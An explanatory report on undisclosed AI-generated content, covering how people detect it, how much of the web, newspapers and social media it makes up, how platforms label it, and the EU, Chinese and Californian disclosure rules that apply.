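# Undisclosed AI-generated content: why people engage with it, how well they detect it, and what disclosure does to trust

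## What counts as undisclosed AI content, and how are detection and trust measured?

Undisclosed AI-generated content is text, images, video or audio that an AI model wholly or largely made and that reaches people without a notice saying so. For example, in the spring of 2026 a local news site called the South Florida Standard published three new stories a day, weekends included, under the bylines of purported local reporters. Its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, had a portrait photograph and a biography that described her as a bilingual mother of two raised in Hialeah. Payne (2026) reported in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* that Delgado and the other staff were AI inventions. The site's operators had run articles from real outlets through AI and republished them. Readers may have learned a lot about the state budget while being mistaken about who wrote the stories.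 The operators said they had not meant to plagiarise.

### Generated, edited and assisted

A model wrote the Standard's text and no real person signed it, so few people would dispute the description. Much other writing is harder to classify. A reporter may draft an article and have a chatbot rework half the paragraphs, or may ask the chatbot only for interview questions and write every sentence alone. Fully AI-made content is material that a model produced entirely from a prompt. AI-edited content starts as a person's work, and a model then changes the wording or the picture. In AI-assisted content, a person does the writing and a model contributes ideas, research or small corrections.

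Estimates of how much content is AI-generated depend heavily on whether they include texts that are only partly AI-written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Some of the authors work for the company that makes it. Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and a further 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked AI-written and others human. The AI share of American newspaper articles is therefore about 5% or about 9%, depending on the definition. The definition matters far more on the opinion pages of three national papers, where Pangram classed 0.11% of nearly 45,000 pieces as AI-generated and 0.85% as mixed. Counting the mixed pieces raises that total almost ninefold.

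Detection programs can also classify the same article differently. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. Russell and colleagues think this is likely because the two programs differ in how they handle text that mixes human and AI writing.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that AI editing changes text differently from AI generation, so the two do not fit on one scale from no AI to all AI. The study compared human texts with texts generated by eight models and with about 273,000 versions edited by three models. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use of words. The edited texts had a slightly more varied vocabulary than their originals but lower entropy.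 A reader or program that has learned to recognise generated prose may therefore miss edited prose. All the models came from openly downloadable families such as Llama and Qwen, so the exact traces may differ in other systems. A single "percentage AI" also doesn't show how the editing was distributed. *MixDetect* (2026), which presents a word-by-word detector, points out that light editing of a whole text and heavy editing of a few sentences can produce similar totals.

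Regulators have also struggled to separate AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The European Union's AI Act requires certain notices and marks on AI content, and a voluntary code explains how to comply. An early draft of the code included a taxonomy separating the two categories. The drafters then removed it completely, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Later Commission guidelines cover both partly and fully AI-generated text but exempt standard editing such as spelling and grammar correction. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes a further exemption from the marking duty for systems that "do not substantially alter the input data", which depends on what counts as a substantial alteration.

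### Labels, marks and detectors

Disclosure is any statement by a maker, publisher or platform that AI was used. The most common form is the AI label, a visible notice that AI generated or altered an item. AI labels are process labels, which describe how an item was made, whereas harm labels warn that it may mislead. For example, a genuine photograph with a false caption should carry only a harm label, while an accurate AI-written weather report should carry only an AI label. The EU's optional icons are process labels. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* lists a basic AI marker and variants for fully AI-generated and partly modified content.

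A provenance mark is machine-readable metadata or an invisible watermark that records an item's AI origin. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for adding the marks, and the organisations that deploy the systems responsible for adding visible labels. A picture can therefore carry an intact watermark but remain undisclosed to viewers if the platform displays nothing. According to the European Commission's summary, the duty to label text applies only to publications on matters of public interest "without human review or editorial control", so an AI-written article can appear without a label if an editor has checked it and taken responsibility for it.

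An AI detector, such as Pangram, estimates from the content alone whether AI made an item, or how much of it. It needs no cooperation from the maker, but it can flag human work as AI and miss work that AI made. Without an identifying mark or an admission, investigators often have to infer AI use. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, followed several local sites for months. On one, they found new stories under the name of Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left almost four years earlier and had not written them. Even so, they could say only that the sites may be using AI.

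### Scoring a judge

The simplest score for a human judge or a program is detection accuracy, the share of items it correctly classes as AI-made or human-made. Guessing gives 50% when the two kinds are equally common. Accuracy combines the detection rate, which is the share of AI items flagged as AI, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human items wrongly flagged as AI.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
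|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.14 | 0.77 |

Both are right 130 times out of 200, yet they are not equally good. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering, separates skill from habit. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of "AI-ness", that these impressions form one bell curve for human texts and another, further up the scale, for AI texts, and that the reader says "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

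d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0. For reader A, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78; for reader B, it is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03. Response bias is a judge's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item. The usual index, c, is minus the average of the same two z-scores, and a positive value means a tendency to answer "human". Reader B tells the texts apart better but is more reluctant to call one AI-generated. For a judge with no response bias, a d′ of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy, 1 to about 69% and 2 to about 84%.

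The tie in accuracy between A and B also depends on half the texts being AI-made. If only one text in ten is AI-made, A's accuracy is 69% and B's is 85%. Most of the texts that either reader flags were then written by people, because only 18% of those A flags and 31% of those B flags are AI-made.

Real judges can be much more biased towards one answer than these two. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people correctly classed 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of AI ones, which shows almost no bias. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits, which on its own would suggest an excellent detector, but it recognised only 31.8% of the real ones.

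A very large d′ also warrants some suspicion. The z-score of zero is minus infinity, so a judge who never raises a false alarm has no finite d′ until the researcher adjusts the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes a common adjustment, which adds half a case to the number of flagged items and one to the total. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) reported an average human d′ of 7.01 for deepfakes, here synthetic videos of talking faces. They had first averaged the ratings of about 17 people per clip, which cancels out individual mistakes and left almost no false alarms. For one generator, the averaged ratings caught 27 of 40 fakes with no false alarms, and the published d′ is 6.82. The half-case adjustment gives a d′ of roughly 2.7 for the same counts, but both figures measure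 the group's averaged ratings rather than one person's ability to judge a video.

### Noticing, believing, trusting, sharing

Studies often conflate four outcomes: detection, perceived accuracy, trust in the sender, and engagement. Detection means thinking that a model made the item. Perceived accuracy is how true people judge the content to be. Trust in the sender is how far they rely on the person, company or outlet behind it, and engagement covers reactions, comments, shares, clicks and follows. For example, someone who learned the truth about the South Florida Standard would have good reason to stop trusting Sofia Delgado, but much less reason to doubt that the legislature's budget talks had broken down. Researchers call a drop in ratings after people learn of AI use a disclosure penalty, but the drop may be in ratings of the work, its sender or both.

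In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed 30 posts each to 765 online participants in the United States, India and Singapore and to 20 students. After each post, they asked whether it was computer-generated, whether the participant believed it and whether they would share it with friends. The AI posts came mostly from ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants' average detection score (d′) was 1.64, which Shen and colleagues call slightly better than guessing, though an unbiased judge with that score would be right almost 80% of the time. In general, the more strongly participants suspected that AI had made a post, the less they believed it and the less they wanted to share it.

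The link was weak, however. Shen and colleagues compared two sets of 50 posts, both of which participants thought were about 90% likely to be AI-made. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share averaged 0.65 for one set and 0.05 for the other. Because the researchers chose the posts for their sharing scores, the comparison doesn't show how common popular, obviously AI-made posts are, but it does show that people can think a post is AI-made and still want to share it.

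The same study combines two outcomes in its "trustworthiness" score, which is belief in a post minus the perceived likelihood that it is AI-generated. A post that people half believe and are certain is human-made scores 0.5, and so does a post that they fully believe but think is 50% likely to be AI-generated. Suspicion of AI therefore lowers the score even when belief in the post stays the same. The questionnaire also had no questions about the sender, and the sharing figures are stated intentions, which may differ from what people do on a real platform.

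### The laboratory question and the feed

Most detection figures come from tasks that ask people directly whether something is AI-generated. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) showed 32 American intelligence analysts images from a set that was half real and half AI-generated. The analysts labeled each image "Real" or "AI-generated", with unlimited time and the option to zoom in. Before any training, they were right 72% of the time. People scrolling through a feed aren't asked this question, look at each item only briefly, and are usually wondering whether it is funny or useful. Being prompted may itself make a large difference to detection. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed one small experiment in which people whom the researchers had warned about a possible chatbot were right 85% of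 the time, compared with 52% for people without the warning.

The share of AI texts also differs between the laboratory and daily life, which affects even a perfectly attentive reader. In theory, telling judges how common AI texts are should change their bias but not their d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses that prediction to test language models as judges, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are AI-made. The same reasoning applies to people. For a reader with a d′ of 1 who wants to be right as often as possible, the best threshold catches 69% of AI texts when half the texts are AI-made, but fewer than 5% when one in ten is. In the second case, lowering the threshold would add more false accusations than correct ones. So a reader who almost never identifies text as AI-made in daily life may be just as skilled as one who does respectably in the laboratory.

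Many published tests also used models older than those in use in December 2026, which a paper's date can hide. Kamali and colleagues published in June 2026 but tested the analysts in 2024, on images from that period's versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The video generators in Hasan and colleagues' 2026 paper date from 2021 to 2024. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), from October, reports a d′ for human judges of 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in another against answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, but the portrait test had already included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Newer generators probably leave fewer visible faults, so old scores would overstate how well people detect current content. Readers have also had longer to learn the patterns of AI prose, which would make detection easier, and only a new test can show which effect is larger for a given kind of content.

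## How much AI-generated content reaches people without a label?

Three large studies from 2026 estimated the AI-written share of the web at 10%, about 24% and about 50%. All three used pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of public webpages roughly once a month, and relied wholly or partly on Pangram's detectors. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different pages. None of the teams checked whether a page carried an AI notice, so their totals include some disclosed content.

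### A tenth, a quarter or a half

The lowest figure, 10%, comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 random English-language pages from July 2026 through Open Pangram, a downloadable version of the detector. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages. Many of the sampled pages were older than ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after the release, the share was 35%.

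The 35% figure comes only from pages with a publication date in their code, which are 10% to 15% of all pages, according to the methodology from Pew Research Center. These pages are not a random subset, because blog posts and news stories usually have dates, while shop listings and contact pages usually don't. The methodology also cites a study of the Internet Archive that found 35% for newly published websites.

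Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages in all languages, archived between January 2019 and August 2026, for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

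The highest figure is for new articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and classed 49.9% of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated, compared with 49.6% a year earlier.

| Source | Pages counted | What counts as AI | AI share |
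|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages of any age, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 24% |
| Graphite | New English articles, January to March 2026 | Primarily AI-generated | 50% |

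Graphite's definition of AI content is the narrowest of the three, so it should have produced the lowest share if all three had looked at the same pages. But Graphite's choice of pages raised its share by more than the narrow definition lowered it. It counted only pages with a publication date, at least 100 words and the hidden tags that identify an article to search engines. Companies that publish articles to attract search traffic have good reason to add those tags and to save money by having AI write the text.

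The AI-written share of the whole web can rise while the share among new articles stays at 50%, because the new articles join an archive of mostly human-written pages. For example, an archive of 1,000 human-written pages that gains 100 pages a year, half of them AI-written, would be 4.5% AI-written after one year, 8.3% after two and 11.5% after three. The yearly gains in this example shrink, however, while those that Visokay and colleagues measured grew. AI writing may therefore still be spreading among the shop, company and other pages that Graphite left out, or site owners may be using it to rewrite old pages.

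### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

False positives raise the count of AI pages, and missed AI pages lower it. If p is the true AI share, then:

flagged share = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Solving for p gives the usual correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a detector flags 12% of pages, catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, the true share of AI pages is (12 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 11.4%. The two errors almost cancel out here, but they often don't. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI texts in a test of languages other than English. With that detection rate and the other figures unchanged, the true share would be about 29%.

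Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. Very little AI text was on the web before 2022, so they treated flags on pages archived before then as false positives. They measured detection rates on texts known to be AI-written. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the AI share together, which gave an AI share of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026.

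That range understates the uncertainty. The correction divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, so it is reliable only when that gap is large. The team also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but its gap in the fitted model was close to zero, so it did little better than guessing. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram. For non-English pages, Open Pangram's gap was 37 percentage points, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the result by almost three percentage points. The non-English test texts also came from models of around 2023.

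Detector error explains little of the difference between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and it detected about 73% of fully AI-generated English text in tests by Visokay and colleagues. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

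The two teams' choices about pages and thresholds probably matter more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of archived captures. Among the pages they kept, AI text was about half as common on short pages as on long ones. They also seem to have used a lower threshold for flagging a page, since Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022. Pew's page texts may also have included menus and footers, which would dilute the signs of AI writing. How much each choice contributes is unclear, so the true share for English pages could be well below 33%.

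The correction changes Graphite's result only from 49.9% to 49.6%, using averages across its three detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed at most 2% of articles the researchers generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. However, Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had revised.

### What exists and what people read

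These estimates count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it. To see where AI text is concentrated, Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the most central sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The most central sites include WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times. The least central belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Differences in language, page length and type of web address explain almost none of the gap.

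The most central group contains only about 900 sites and held 4% of the pages over the whole period, but someone who clicked on links at random would have spent about 30% of their time there. The two least central groups held about 70% of the pages in August 2026 and account for 79% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. Similarly, AI text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The average page people read is therefore probably less likely to contain AI text than the average page on the web.

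Many people reach web pages through a search engine. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing between February and August 2025 and examined 18,169 of the resulting sites. They classified 13.6% of these as having informational text written mostly by AI. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44% of the questions and in the top twenty for 64%. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

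Graphite, by contrast, reports that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suggests that this is why publishers stopped expanding their use of AI. Both findings could be true, since Google and Bing rank pages differently and how-to questions are an obvious target for mass-produced guides. He and Govindan also classified whole sites, while Graphite classified individual articles.

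The 13.6% figure is probably too low for current searches. In September 2026, just after Wix overhauled its AI website builder, He and Govindan used it to make 67 new sites. Their method, which uses the Binoculars detector, detected none of them, although it had detected nearly all the sites they made with the same builder in 2025. A version using Pangram's commercial detector detected all 67, but applying it to 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

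### Newspapers

In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, in which Pangram flagged about 9% of articles, the share was also lower at papers with larger circulations. It was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers could match only about half the articles to circulation figures, most of which dated from around 2019.

AI scores also varied by type of story, averaging about 28% for weather reports, 16% for science and technology, and 4% for war and conflict. One owner, Advance Publications, used AI in 81% of its weather stories and disclosed this. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 but only 0.7% of other articles. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives, and regular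 columnists almost never had a piece flagged.

In newspapers, AI use was much higher in languages other than English (31%) than in English (8%). The pattern is reversed across the whole web, but the newspaper figure mostly reflects Spanish-language reporting in the United States, where local bilingual outlets may rely heavily on automated translation and other AI tools. The web figure covers every kind of page from every country.

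The researchers checked flagged articles by hand to see how often newspapers disclosed AI use. The version in the July 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics reports five disclosures among 100 articles. The preprint reports seven among 200 articles, each from a different newspaper. Of those 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two prohibited it. In both versions, at least 95% of the articles checked had no disclosure, though AI may have only lightly edited some of them.

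Undisclosed AI use also came with more factual errors. The researchers found at least one made-up claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 classed as human-written. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

Some of the audit's researchers work for the company behind Pangram, which may benefit commercially from a high estimate. The audit did include a check that doesn't rely on the company's accuracy claims. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The rate may be higher for ordinary local news. Graphite measured 1.8% for a later version of Pangram on web articles from before ChatGPT. If that rate applied to newspapers, the audit's estimate would fall from 9% to about 7.5%.

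### Marketing

Companies took up AI writing early. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. The estimate is based on changes in word frequencies across the whole collection, so it can't identify which releases used AI. Journalists also pass on AI-generated text without knowing it. For example, Russell and colleagues found an article in the Calexico Chronicle that appeared human-written except for an official quotation, which seemed to be AI-generated.

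Many AI-written websites exist to sell something or to show adverts. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of the mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl sample and 60% of the other sites. Many of the AI-written sites belonged to businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. The AI-written sites were less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3% compared with 9%), which suggests that their owners earn more from one-off visits than from regular readers.

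Some site owners publish on a very large scale. He and Govindan traced 18 sites, with more than 290,000 posts between them, to a single advertising account. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites carried no adverts but linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings, so their articles may have been meant more for search engines than for people.

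Product reviews and adverts are harder to count. Most individual reviews are shorter than the 500 characters that Visokay and colleagues required, and many adverts appear only inside apps and social feeds, which Common Crawl can't copy. The web estimates therefore leave out much of the marketing that people see.

### Labels on social platforms

In the summer of 2026, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube were all adding AI labels automatically, but they missed most of the realistic fakes found in the largest recent audit. For that audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms at the end of August by searching for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five related to AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform.

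The researchers looked for deepfakes as EU law defines them, meaning realistic AI-generated or manipulated images and videos that a viewer could take for authentic. They found 43 among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, and 14 of those (33%) carried a platform label. With so few deepfakes, sampling error alone means the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The sample also can't show how common deepfakes are in an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose the search terms.

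The deepfakes with available view counts, including those from the AI-related searches, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. The count of AI-generated posts may leave out the most convincing fakes, because the researchers classed a post as AI-generated only if it had clear visual signs. They had found no clear signs in five posts that turned out to carry a platform AI label.

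The share of the 10,722 posts that carried a label ranged from 5% on X to 34% on Instagram, partly because a quarter of the search terms were about AI. Viewers don't always notice a label that is in the platform's data. Only 60% of the labels on Instagram were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube. The rest appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

Earlier audits found even less labelling by the platforms themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the nonprofit AI Forensics, which found AI content in about a quarter of the top results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. About half of this content was labelled on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram, mostly by the people who posted it. A later study of TikTok accounts that automate posts with AI found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts. In the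 2026 data, creators had added roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, so the platforms now add more than half.

### What happens to provenance marks on upload

Automatic labelling works mainly by reading provenance marks, such as Google's SynthID watermark or signed records of a file's origin that follow the C2PA industry standard. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files on the four platforms from an empty account and checked for labels a day later.

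The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Seven uploads came from Luma, a tool that had added only a visible watermark. Free checking tools had found machine-readable marks in the other 52, and the platforms labelled 34 of those, or 65%.

The failures differed by platform. TikTok labelled Google's and Grok's files but not OpenAI's, while X labelled OpenAI's but not Adobe's. YouTube labelled neither OpenAI's nor Grok's videos. In an earlier 2026 test, the publication Indicator found labels on about half of AI uploads to YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram. That test covered fewer AI tools, so Instagram's much higher figure in September may reflect both better labelling and a different set of files.

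Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see which marks remained. Most of the original marks were gone, except the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. TikTok consistently added a new mark to files it had labelled, and YouTube did so for some, but most downloads had no record of the platform's label. So someone who saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another may unintentionally remove the evidence that the second platform needs to label it.

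### Who has to disclose AI content?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act says that makers of AI tools must add machine-readable marks and that those who use the tools must add visible notices. For images, video and audio, visible notices are required only on deepfakes, and people using the tools for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption could cover a large share of what people post on social media. Someone who shares a fake flood video for fun may not have to label it under the Act.

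These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The September upload test therefore took place while older tools still had time to comply. If the test were repeated in 2027, more files might carry marks, but the platforms would not necessarily add more labels, because they missed many of the marks that were present in September.

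A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't strictly require them. The European Commission's election guidelines recommend such labels and say they should stay on content when people reshare it. Because the Act applies to platforms, it can cover posts by private users whom the AI Act exempts. It doesn't specify what a label should look like or how many deepfakes a platform may miss.

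Platforms' labeling rules also vary. In August 2026, Instagram required creators to label realistic AI video and audio but not images. X then had no general requirement for creators to label AI content, although it prohibited some kinds of manipulated media.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, put more of the duty on platforms. Companies that offer AI generators must add visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata, label any content that has it, and mark content as suspected AI when they detect other signs. Users must declare AI content they post.

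California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025, is taking effect in stages. Since August 2026, makers of AI image, video and audio tools with more than a million monthly users have had to embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to look for such marks and show users what they contain.

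## How well can readers tell AI writing from human writing?

For several years, the usual answer was that readers can't. In 2021, Clark and colleagues showed 780 online workers stories, news articles and recipes written by people or by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT. The workers' accuracy was 50% to 58%, according to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. Their accuracy was 50% to 52%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). The models in both studies are long obsolete, and Clark's workers took part before ChatGPT existed, so few of them can have had any practice at recognizing AI writing.

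### Ordinary readers

The April 2026 review by Ramos covers 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%, but both extremes come from tiny groups judging text. The 100% comes from two poetry critics who each identified an AI-generated poem. Two people guessing between a pair of poems would both be right one time in four. The 28% comes from 20 university language instructors who judged translations from English into Arabic. It counts only the machine translations, so the instructors may simply have been reluctant to answer "machine".

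Ramos concludes in a review that people in general are not reliably better than chance. Only two of the review's 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly classified 66% of narrative texts, and in the other, researchers had warned participants about a possible chatbot.

This count is strict because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each one read. For example, two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, scores that are possible only with dozens of judgments. Treating the two raters as a sample of two gives a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 100%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

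Even so, many individual results are close to 50%. In one test, 151 online consumers correctly classified 53.2% of genuine and AI-generated restaurant reviews. In another, 80 people made 800 judgments of restaurant reviews and got about half of them right. Professional and academic documents seem slightly easier to classify. Ramos's average for personal statements, manuscripts and essays, weighted by the number of judges, is 58%.

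Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help readers much. Medical school admissions readers correctly classified 56% of personal statements, and experienced oral surgeons correctly classified 54% of full-length manuscripts in their own field. University lecturers in Germany recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) provides the best single estimate of an ordinary reader's accuracy, because it tested many people on many kinds of text. Its 214 participants judged whether texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts came from a set of 500 in ten genres, half of them AI-generated, and 7,943 judgments remained after quality checks. Accuracy was about 59%, with a slight tendency to answer "human". For a judge without that tendency, 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46,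 which means that AI and human texts make heavily overlapping impressions on a reader. Participants barely improved with practice. Two detection programs scored 88% on the same mix of texts.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 refined six real posts from before 2020, and 214 LinkedIn users then judged whether the posts they saw were written entirely by a human. Participants were right only 49.1% of the time, which, taken alone, seems to show no skill.

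However, three of the four posts that each person saw were AI-edited, and the 49.1% counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. When participants gave a definite answer, they thought AI had been involved in 50% of the edited posts and 25% of the originals. That is a d′ of 0.67, or an accuracy of about 63% if both kinds of post count equally. These readers had some ability to tell the posts apart, but they tended to assume that AI had not been involved. The result comes from only six original posts, so it may not hold for LinkedIn in general.

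The most pessimistic recent result is for news. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people used a slider to rate whether a person or a machine had written each news fragment. Across 2,318 judgments, average ratings for AI and human fragments did not differ reliably. The AI fragments came from six models, including GPT-4o and several small open models, and participants rated the output of all six about the same.

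This is weak evidence that people can't tell AI writing from human writing, because about 98% of the fragments were AI-written. If the judgments split the same way, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its stated minimum of five fragments per person would mean more than 5,000 judgments, over twice the reported total.

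*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a second paper from the same platform, has a similar problem because about 97% of its 2,438 judgments, made by 504 people, concerned AI text. Answers that took more than 34 seconds were right about the source 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster ones. But when almost every text is AI-written, accuracy mostly measures how often people answer "machine". The slower readers may have been more suspicious without being better at telling AI and human writing apart.

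### Readers who are usually right

Two studies found people who were much better at detecting AI writing. Neither is among the 30 that Ramos reviewed, perhaps because Ramos searched only one database, which may miss computer science research. The first is *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), the first two of whom later worked on the newspaper audit. The researchers paid freelancers to read 300 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, wrote the other half from the same headlines.

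Four of the readers never used AI or didn't use it for writing. In the first batch, they flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones, a d′ of 0.13. Five others, who often used AI for writing or editing, flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of 3.2. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

These five were not typical AI users. One came from Russell and colleagues' original group of five readers. The researchers then recruited ten more people who had edited AI text and worked as writers or editors, but only four of them passed both a short screening test and the full first batch of articles. Because that batch was used to select readers, the other 240 articles are a fairer test. On those, the five averaged about 90% accuracy individually, ranging from 76% to 97%, and their majority vote was correct on 239 of the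 240.

Voting explains most of the difference between 90% and near-perfection. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. Five ordinary readers who are each right 59% of the time would reach only about 67% by voting. A carefully selected panel can therefore get 299 out of 300 right, but 90% is a better guide to what one very good reader can do.

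In the other study, by Wang and colleagues, 19 judges averaged 87.6% accuracy on almost 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages. The study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 but dates from February 2025, and its AI texts come from GPT-4o and other models of that period. The judges were students and researchers in language technology who read texts in their native languages. Wang and colleagues left out people with little AI experience because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability.

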